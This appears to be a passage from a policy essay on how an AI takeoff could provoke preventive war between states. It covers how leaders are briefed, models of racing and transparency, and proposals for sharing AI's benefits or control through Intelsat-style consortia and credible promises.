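The year before, in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt accepted that some futures may go better because some people don't understand what is happening, but thought deliberately hiding information would be a "very non-robust" strategy.

It would work only if nobody else told leaders about AI, and many people already have. According to *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), more than a dozen governments had by then announced national AI initiatives, and Putin's view that the leading nation in AI would rule the world was common in capitals. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar claim from Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

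Leaders have therefore already heard the more dangerous part of the message, that AI decides everything. They are less likely to have heard the reasons to doubt it, or what they would lose by acting on it. If careful analysts kept quiet, leaders would still hear from people with something to gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which has opposed some regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race against China.

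Silence also affects when leaders learn about a takeoff. Suppose a leader who finds out midway through is twice as likely to attack as one who learned years earlier, and a leader who never finds out doesn't attack. Silence is then safer only if the leader has a better than even chance of never finding out. That seems very unlikely in a great power, whose intelligence agencies watch its rivals' AI projects and whose own companies build similar systems.

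The case for not informing leaders is probably strongest in China. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so a foreign campaign to convince Beijing that superintelligence is near could create a fear that few people there now have. But Chinese officials can read what American officials and companies say about AI and draw their own conclusions. Outsiders can do almost nothing to stop them from hearing about AI, though they have some influence over what else they hear.

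### Which lessons push towards war

The example of states A and B shows why the content of a briefing matters. If d is A's estimate of the chance that it will lose everything by waiting, waiting is worth 50(1 − d) to A. War is worth 50 minus A's losses from fighting, and when those losses were 10, A attacked once d passed 0.2.

Now suppose A learns that war would cost it 30 rather than 10. Fighting is then worth only 20, so A attacks only if d is above 0.6. In general, if war costs A c, the threshold is c/50. Learning about AI's power raises d and brings A closer to attacking, while learning about the cost of war raises the threshold.

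| What A believes | Value of waiting | Value of war | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any briefing: d is 0.1, war costs 10 | 45 | 40 | Waits |
| After a lesson on AI's power: d is 0.3, war costs 10 | 35 | 40 | Attacks |
| After lessons on AI's power and war's cost: d is 0.3, war costs 30 | 35 | 20 | Waits |
| After the same lessons, with AI's power exaggerated: d is 0.7, war costs 30 | 15 | 20 | Attacks |

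The same lesson can be harmless for one leader but lead another to start a war. If the loss from war is 10, raising d from 0.05 to 0.15 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 leads to war. A briefer who doesn't know what the leader already believes can't tell which will happen.

What leaders learn about a rival's intentions also matters. If A thinks B has a 50 per cent chance of becoming dominant but only a 30 per cent chance of using that dominance to take everything, d is 0.15 and A waits. *Hedging for Better Bets* reaches a stronger result in a formal model, where preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. In the model, limited containment short of war makes friendly behaviour more convincing, because a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly.

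Warnings about unlikely catastrophes need particular care. In the example, a 25 per cent chance of losing everything and a 50 per cent chance of losing half are equally bad for A. But *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) models states that borrow to pay for war, and finds that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. A vivid account of an improbable AI victory could therefore do more harm than a sober account of a likely and moderate one. Leaders still need to hear about extreme cases, but they should also hear what they could do about them short of attacking.

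Teaching leaders how much they would lose in a war may also just lead them to choose sabotage instead. Suppose a cyberattack would mean a loss of only 2 for A and has an even chance of preventing the shift. It saves A's 50 with probability d/2, so it is worth trying once d passes 0.08, however terrible a war would be. A briefing on the harm of war should therefore cover how sabotage could lead to one. If A thinks the cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war in which it would lose 30, the attack's expected loss rises from 2 to 8 and the threshold for d rises to 0.32.

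### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

So far A has been guessing at B's progress. In their chapters of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether A would be safer if it could see more.

Kreps considers ambiguity the main danger, arguing that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive. Kreps blames this kind of uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Published test results, the size of computing clusters and descriptions of new models would let governments follow each other's progress without the full disclosure that Kreps stops short of requesting. Kreps also hopes that AGI could simulate how a crisis might unfold and give rivals similar forecasts. The forecasts would arrive only after the most ambiguous period, and governments would have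 to trust the simulations.

Brundage thinks speed is the danger and cites AI companies' behavior as evidence. By 2025, leading developers gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Governments under similar pressure could make similar choices. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and hard thinking about deterrence, but Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

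Brundage and Kreps disagree less than they seem to. Brundage also wants governments to be able to check on one another, and Kreps favours speed mainly because it would shorten the ambiguous period. But a faster race might well be more secretive, since competitors desperate to win have more to hide. The two also assume very different timetables. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is nearer the truth, accelerating would remove little ambiguity and use up time that governments need to prepare, so the case for speed is weak, though the case for openness is still good.

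Research on preventive war mostly supports openness. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that decides whether to invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, fits this pattern.

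Peace under full transparency depends on a state being able to hold back when it knows its rival is watching. Debs and Monteiro distinguish military investment, which a government chooses, from economic growth, which is hard to stop. AI development involves both. If a rival's companies pulled ahead for commercial reasons, transparency might only confirm a government's fears. Delaney thinks shared knowledge of the most advanced AI probably lowers the risk of war, but similarly allows that a country could become more worried by what it learned.

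### Why a race alarms the other side

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the argument for racing against itself. Its advocates assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But then the rival's government understands it too, and will see the race as a threat to its survival that may justify an attack. A state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

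- Its rivals have not realised how much is at stake. But then they are not racing, and there is little reason to race against them.
- It can hide how far it has got, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- Its rivals think they may win. The race must then be very close, and nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

Racing ahead in AI achieves little if rivals can steal the research and keep pace. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

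This argument assumes, but does not show, that superintelligence would be decisive, and someone who expects nuclear deterrence to survive can reject that assumption. But the argument does reveal a common gap in briefings. A leader who learns that AI is decisive, but not that rivals have heard the same thing, has a reason to race and no warning of how those rivals will react.

Katzke and Futerman believe that leaders who understood the whole situation would hold back as long as they thought their rivals would. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. Holding back is the better choice whenever the rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. Cooperation looks this easy only because they put such a low value on winning. In the earlier illustration based on Abraham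 and colleagues' model, the threshold was two in three.

In another of their examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. So they go ahead. More evidence about the danger would change their decision only if it doubled their estimate of the risk, whereas evidence that China was unlikely to build superintelligence could change it at once. Such leaders might therefore benefit most from a briefing on whether China is likely to build it.

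### What happens when rivals know how close they are

Evidence about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

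With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 4, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if both are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The result can reverse when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if both capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows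 only its own.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ after subtracting safety, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, the weaker state has a fair chance, and when m is very high, the smallest lead settles the matter. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main illustration the change comes at an m of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less.

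Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information could have prevented much of that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. These cases show how the model might apply but are weak tests of it, since both races had other causes.

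In both models, the disasters are accidents with the technology and states can't attack their rivals, so the models don't contradict Debs and Monteiro. Openness could make war less likely while making a close race more reckless. But secrecy can also reduce safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms agree to slow down but can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

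People may also react worse to falling behind than these models assume. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, although theory predicts that some of them would give up. National leaders may behave differently from people playing a game, but a briefer should not expect a leader who hears that the race is lost to accept it calmly. Telling a leader that victory is certain is also risky, because a confident front-runner may be more willing to race, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

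In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cut corners because they expect a small lead to be decisive. A briefer can influence that expectation, but usually can't control how close the race is or how much each side can see. If leaders learn why a lead of a few months would probably not overcome nuclear deterrence, it should be safer for them to know that a rival is close behind.

### Talking of a race or of a common cause

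Cotton-Barratt argues that people who see the takeoff as a contest between nations are more likely to let national pride drive their decisions, and so presents it as a shared challenge. Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* likewise argues that the perception of a race is more dangerous than falling behind, because that perception could lead every country to rush unsafe AI into use.

There is little direct evidence about how either frame affects leaders. In an experiment at Stanford University, about two thirds of students cooperated when a game was called the Community Game, but only about a third did when the same game was called the Wall Street Game. This shows that a label can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. The result may not apply to heads of government, who have far more at stake than students and have advisers to explain the payoffs.

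Sceptics answer that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. On this view, a country that adopted the language of common cause when its rival did not would lose. *Against racing to AGI* replies that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so part of the competition exists because people believe in it. Both claims can be true. The language of common cause is most useful where both sides have underestimated a danger they share, but it cannot remove a real conflict over who will hold power afterwards.

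Warning leaders that advanced AI could kill everyone can also raise the risk of war. It gives A less reason to build such AI but more reason to stop B from building it, since B's mistake would kill A's people too. In the example, this raises d. Katzke and Futerman quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to such AI and has written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Anyone who tells leaders about a shared danger should therefore also explain how countries could reduce it together, because leaders may otherwise decide to deal with it alone.

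### Rules for a briefer

These rules follow from the arguments above, and nobody has tested them on real leaders.

- Ask what the official already believes about AI's power and about the cost of war, because the effect of the same facts depends on the starting point.
- Never present an estimate of AI's power without the likely results of attacking, including how sabotage could escalate.
- Give the rival's progress as a range, and keep what it could do apart from what it is likely to do.
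- Explain how one's own programme looks from the other capital.
- Offer at least one useful step other than attacking or giving in.
- Write nothing that would be dangerous if the rival read it, because it may.
- Don't shade the truth to keep the peace. A leader who catches the briefer exaggerating the cost of war will discount the rest.

For example, suppose B has just automated most of its AI research, and an adviser has one minute with A's head of government. This message would be dangerous:

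> B has automated its AI research and could have superintelligence within a year. Whoever builds it first will control the world, and no promise B makes now will bind it then. We can't catch up. B's data centres are exposed today, but it is moving them underground.

The message presents an uncertain advantage as a fact and leaves out the losses from war, and its last sentence encourages an attack before the chance disappears. Even so, a serious analyst might defend almost every sentence in it. If the message raises the leader's d from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the believed losses from war at 10, the leader attacks.

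A better message would report the same event:

> B has automated most of its AI research. We expect its lead over us to grow from four months to between six months and two years. We think there is about a one in four chance that B could eventually dominate us, but our submarines can still retaliate and we know of no way B could find them all. Bombing B's data centres would probably delay it by months, but either bombing or a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. B may fear that we are about to strike, so we suggest calling its leader today to say that we are not and to propose talks on what each side would need to see from the other. We will update this estimate in two weeks.

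This message describes the danger frankly. It raises d to 0.25, which would be enough for war if the leader still put the losses from war at 10. But the leader now puts them at 30 or more, which raises the threshold to at least 0.6, and also has an alternative to attacking that can begin the same day.

The second message works only if it is true. If A's analysts put the chance of domination at 70 per cent and the losses from war at 30, an honest briefing would make war more likely, however it was worded. Preventing that would require a change in the situation, such as a credible promise from B.

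## Choosing what to promise

A promise can help prevent war only if it addresses what the other side fears. A share of AI's profits won't reassure a government that expects to be conquered, and a government that mainly fears being left poor may not need a veto over its rival's AI. Researchers have proposed six main kinds of promise, and each leaves some fear in place.

| Promise | Fear it answers | Fear it leaves |
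|---|---|---|
| Not to threaten a rival's survival or sovereignty | Conquest, or a forced change of government | Slow decline into dependence |
| Not to attack a rival's AI programme | Sabotage or a surprise strike | What the rival will do with its AI |
| To share economic gains | Being left poor | The giver may stop paying |
| To share decisions about AI | Having no say over a technology that changes everything | Deadlock, or losing every vote |
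| To develop the most advanced AI jointly | A rival getting there first | A partner may seize the project |
| To rule out certain military uses | A particular weapon | Other weapons, including ones nobody has thought of |

Patell and Guest propose that the United States promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made that easy. The promise might not have to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up eventually. But it would have to cover American companies as well as the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. Some may object that such a promise is a concession to an enemy. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging.

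A pledge to respect China's borders would do little for Chinese leaders who fear losing power at home. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) includes assurances about the treatment of another state's party leaders in its list of what the United States could offer. Such assurances might work better, but they would protect a repressive government as well as its country.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, as part of a wider strategy. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to strike or lose. Even so, the pledge demands more from the state that is behind. In the example of states A and B, A is behind, and its ability to attack is one of B's main reasons to offer it anything. If A gave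 that up and got nothing back, it would still fear B and would have less to bargain with. The pledge therefore makes more sense if B promises in return not to use its lead against A's survival.

Promises about military uses can be much narrower. Justen suggests the United States could agree not to create AI with certain offensive capabilities, or build systems that refuse commands threatening other states. For a weaker state that relies on nuclear retaliation for protection, a promise not to use AI to hunt its missile submarines would be worth more than a general statement about peaceful use.

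Some proposals would avoid the need to divide AI's power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The Center for American Progress suggests a far smaller step, a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI is a public good that everyone should share. Neither country would give up much power by making this declaration, so it would do little to calm a state that feared its rival's power.

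### Why money may not be enough

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a leading state could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Money is the most flexible, since the recipient can spend it on anything. But the giver can stop paying, just as it can cut off access to an AI system that another country's hospitals and ministries rely on. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use this dependence to force policies on the recipient.

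In the example where war is worth 40 to A, suppose B offers A 45. A prefers the offer to war only if A thinks the chance that B will stop paying is below one in nine, because above that the offer is worth less than 40.

Even guaranteed payments might fail if many people and institutions want power for its own sake, as Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. A government could reasonably turn down great wealth if accepting it meant letting a foreign government decide how to defend or govern the country.

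Justen distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from sharing power, which changes it. Handing over a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or a veto over its use counts as sharing power. A very large payment that the giver cannot take back might also count, because the recipient could use it to build its own AI. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI. The United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return for stopping, and China might prefer to attack American data centres before that happened.

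It is easier to imagine a division of AI's benefits that every country prefers to war than a similar division of power. AI could make every country richer, but two countries cannot both dominate each other. They can both be safe from each other's decisions if each can veto the most dangerous ones. Whether sharing power can work therefore depends on whether governments mainly want security or dominance.

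### What sharing power could cost

A veto that protects one state can also stop the others from acting. During a takeoff, a project that needed everyone's consent might be too slow to shut down a dangerous system or respond to a competitor.

Sharing could also spread dangerous abilities. Dennis and colleagues point out that once AI is widely available in some forms, nobody can recall it if a safety problem appears. Justen cites Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s and may have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons. A repressive government could also use shared AI to watch its citizens more closely, so an agreement that made war less likely might leave them worse off.

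The prospect of a share could even speed up the race. Justen notes that if states expect the United States to reward them for slowing down, they may first accelerate their own programmes to have more to bargain with.

The United States could limit these dangers by sharing models that are one to three generations old, offering only narrow systems for uses such as medicine, or monitoring how recipients use the technology and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules. But these controls keep the recipient dependent, which is the problem that sharing power was supposed to solve. Defensive technology that the recipient can keep, such as protection against biological weapons, looks like a better compromise. Missile defences are riskier to share because they could weaken another state's ability to retaliate.

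### A pledge to give away windfall profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any enormous profits. The other party to the contract is a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and uses it for the common good. The paper says the distributor should spend effectively, resist improper influence and seem legitimate to the public, but leaves its exact design open.

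What a company owes depends on its yearly profits as a share of the world's economic output. In their illustrative version, it owes:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output;
- 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output;
- 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent;
- 50 per cent of anything above that.

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion (about $24 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion (about $464 billion). In total it pays $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. No government has to decide when payments start, and the small payments in the 1 per cent bracket let everyone test the system before the sums become large.

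The clause is mainly a remedy for unemployment and inequality, and it would probably do little to prevent a war. People in China now make up roughly 17 per cent of the world's population. If they received that share of the $488 billion, they would get about $83 billion, or 0.03 per cent of world output. The company would keep $4.5 trillion before tax, and the Chinese government would have no say over the AI that earned it.

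### An international consortium like Intelsat

States have shared control of an important technology before. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set it up in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, although the US had a large technological lead and could have acted alone.

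Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so the other members could not outvote it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, which required the support of at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as budgets or launches, this extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the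 Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. This was a good way to prevent deadlock, and in practice most decisions were unanimous.

The first agreement was explicitly temporary. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969. The permanent terms took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

Intelsat shows that a leading state will sometimes give up part of its control, but it is a poor precedent for doing so with an enemy. The United States wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the space race, and it kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviets would delay them. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971. The US military also kept its own satellites, a separation that would be harder with AI because the same model can have civilian and military uses. In an online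 discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader doubted that a project with many members could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea.

### A joint project to build AGI

Forethought's more recent *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI in much more detail and includes a draft treaty, though its author expects many specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that are important to the supply of AI chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would stop training the largest models outside the project unless it gave permission, and the project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI.

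The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy a further 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. These countries would also get access to some of the project's AI and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty, even if they never joined. Countries that broke the rules would lose all of this and could not trade in AI products.

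Voting power would depend on ownership, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

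Despite these limits on American power, the draft treaty could let the United States make every major decision by itself. The draft leaves out the requirement for six founders to agree, and companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would own 52 of the 77 per cent that could vote. That is 67.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough to pass any major decision.

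China fares much worse. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder, but would let it join later. If China stayed out but remained in good standing, it would get a little under 1 per cent of the profits, because half of the 10 per cent is divided equally among countries and the other half by population. Even if China joined and bought the entire 23 per cent, the founders would have 67 per cent of the votes and could overrule it. Forethought acknowledges that a project less likely to include China could lead to racing or conflict, but considers it more feasible than one led by the United Nations. The plan might be a good way to stop the United States from dominating its allies, but it relies almost entirely on the promise to respect sovereignty to stop China from attacking. The US-led partnership with allied countries in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an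 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would probably have the same weakness.

### Terms that two rivals might keep

A project that included both rivals would have to make breaking the agreement unprofitable. Suppose B is ahead in AI, A is its rival, and C is a group of smaller states that make equipment for chip factories. They plan a joint project that would earn 100, and someone proposes these terms (all of the numbers are illustrative):

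| | Computing power | Revenue | Votes | What it gets if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 60% | 45 | 52% | 40, by going alone |
| **A** | 20% | 35 | 30% | 30, by fighting |
| **C** | 20% | 20 | 18% | 10, by staying out |

Everyone appears to gain by joining, but each party keeps its computing power on its own territory and could seize it later. We assume that a party that breaks away with more than half of the total gets 50, because it can outpace the others. A party that leaves with less falls behind and gets half its percentage, so a party with 20 per cent gets 10.

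B's best option is now to join, wait until the project succeeds and then take it over, since 50 is more than 45. A can foresee this. If A thinks there is a one in four chance of a takeover that leaves it with nothing, joining is worth 35 × 0.75, or about 26, and A would prefer to fight. C would still join, because 20 × 0.75 is 15. Offering A more revenue might persuade it to join, but B would still gain from a takeover, so A would be right to become more suspicious.

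Dividing the computing power 40, 40 and 20 removes the reason for the takeover. Either rival would get only 20 by breaking away, much less than it gets by staying in. Two parties could not gain by excluding the third, since they would have 50 to share and every pair already gets at least 55. If A's estimate of the chance of betrayal falls to one in twenty, joining is worth about 33 to A, which no longer wants to fight.

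The voting shares also have to change. With 52 per cent, B wins every simple-majority vote. Even under a two-thirds rule, B and C together have 70 per cent and could vote to cut A's revenue. If A and B each had 40 per cent and C had 20, either A or B could block a major decision, but together they could take C's revenue. The treaty could protect C by requiring each party's consent to any cut in its own share of revenue, without letting C block anything else.

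These terms give A twice as much computing power, which is dangerous if its government might use it to build weapons or repress its people. Shutdown switches and divided models like those in Forethought's plan might deter a takeover without moving as much hardware. If B expected more than 60 from going alone, no division of the revenue would satisfy all three, because A needs at least 30 and C at least 10.

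### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Parties may agree more easily on how to divide gains before they know who will get them. A company that signs the windfall clause promises money it will probably never earn, so signing costs it little. States could reason similarly. If two rivals each have an even chance of winning a prize of 100, each can expect 50. An even split gives each the same 50 without the risk of ending up with nothing, and avoids a race or a war. Once one rival is clearly ahead, an even split would require it to give up half of a prize it could take for itself.

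Waiting for superintelligence to work out the terms would therefore be a mistake. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives agreements to share power as an example of something people can't leave to superintelligence.

Rivals may already disagree about who will win, which makes a deal harder to reach. If A thinks the chances are even and B puts its own chance at 80 per cent, their demands add up to 130 per cent of what is at stake, so they can agree only if they expect their combined losses from racing to exceed 30 per cent. Mazarr observes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, which makes it hard to persuade Washington to accept an even split.

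Intelsat's founders reached agreement quickly, partly because they all expected the American lead to shrink. The United States accepted less influence later in return for control at the start, and the Europeans accepted poor terms because they expected to renegotiate better ones. In an AI takeoff, the lead might grow instead. The leader would then have reason to put off an agreement, and the others would have reason to distrust any offer to improve the terms later.

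Early promises can also fail because too little seems to be at stake. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion, and leaders who see it that way have little reason to accept strange new limits on their power. People may also break an easy promise once it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it was planning to remove the cap to attract investment.

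Governments could compromise by agreeing now on when to negotiate and leaving the terms until later. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, suggests defining a threshold in advance, with technical benchmarks and an expert panel to confirm when AI has crossed it. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and hold an international convention. Governments would not have to guess today what AI will be worth, though by the time they negotiated they might know who was winning. A month is also very short compared with the time Intelsat's members needed, which was two years to agree on temporary terms and about four more to replace them. The convention would probably succeed only if governments arrived with most of an agreement already drafted.

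## Making a promise believable

The hardest objection to any promise about AI is that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break it without being punished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". They say American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney thinks "an honesty system won't cut it" and that an agreement works only if breaking it has serious consequences for the violator.

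Delaney thinks countries could accept a rival's superintelligence if the rival could somehow guarantee not to crush them and shared the wealth it produced. They would then have little reason to risk a nuclear war.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States might give such a guarantee. They largely concede the strongest form of the objection, agreeing that their proposed measures would probably not completely reassure rivals who are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to threaten their survival. But real rivals would be unsure on both points. Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for never considering whether a state could deliberately build trust.

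### How much trust peace requires

In the example of states A and B, war is worth 40 to A and an even split is worth 50. Suppose B, the rising state, promises to leave A its 50 after the takeoff. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will keep this promise, and suppose a broken promise leaves A with nothing. If the shift in power is certain, waiting is worth 50q to A, so A waits only if q is at least 0.8.

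Less trust is enough if B may never become dominant. With an even chance of that, waiting is worth 25 + 25q, and q has to be only 0.6. A more destructive war also lowers the requirement. If fighting costs A 30 instead of 10, war is worth 20, and a q of 0.4 keeps the peace even when the shift is certain. In general, if the shift has probability s and war costs A an amount c, A waits when

q ≥ 1 − c/(50s).

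If the shift has a 50% chance of happening and the loss from war is 30, the right side is negative, so A waits even if it is sure that a dominant B would betray it.

Hendrycks and Khoja may therefore be right that no government would fully trust such a promise, but A only has to prefer the gamble to a war. However, a government that scores subjection at −50 instead of 0 loses twice as much from betrayal, so it needs a higher q of 0.9 if the shift is certain and war costs 10.

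### Why trust is hard to earn

Patell and Guest describe two problems that a takeoff would make worse. One, the power-shift problem, is that today's evidence of how a state will behave and today's penalties for breaking a promise may mean little once AI has made that state much more powerful. How the United States behaves while other countries can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger.

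The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Most models of signalling give each state a fixed "type", here meaning how much it would want to use a decisive advantage to crush its rivals. But governments lose elections, and leaders change their minds, perhaps because dominance has come within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the weaker state holds back only if the chance of such a change is at most the cost of war divided by the loss from betrayal. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 50, that limit is one fifth, which matches the q of 0.8 above.

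Suppose each new government in B has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning the promise. The promise then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving two changes of government, which is just enough to keep A from attacking. If it has to survive three, the chance falls to 73 per cent and A attacks. A promise that only has to last until A catches up is therefore much easier to believe than a permanent one.

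### Why an aggressive state can copy an expensive gesture

States usually try to overcome distrust with costly signals. Patell and Guest classify these signals as the political scientist Kai Quek does, by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later.

A state ties its hands by ensuring that it would lose a lot if it broke its word. A president might promise in public to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. Suppose dominance would let B take A's 50. If B would lose 60 by breaking the promise, even an aggressive B will keep it, so A does not need to know what B's leaders want. If B would lose only 20, an aggressive B will make the promise, wait, and break it for a net gain of 30.

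The penalty for breaking a promise to a rival would probably be too small to make the promise believable. American voters might not punish a president for betraying an adversary if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments would have lost most of their power to punish anyone. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a leader might rather run an admired and prosperous country than rule the world by force, but they doubt this would be enough on its own.

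Sunk costs are payments that a state makes up front and cannot recover. They can help make a threat believable, since a government that cared little about a dispute would not pay to mobilise its army. They do not work as a sign of restraint, because an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from being left alone. Suppose A will attack unless B first burns some of its own wealth, and a war would cost B 10. A peaceful B will burn up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive B will burn up to 60, because it avoids the war and can later take 50 from A. Any amount too high for an aggressive B is therefore also too high for a peaceful one, so burning wealth cannot show A that B is peaceful.

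Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, have the same weakness. The state pays them later, but it pays whether or not it keeps its promise.

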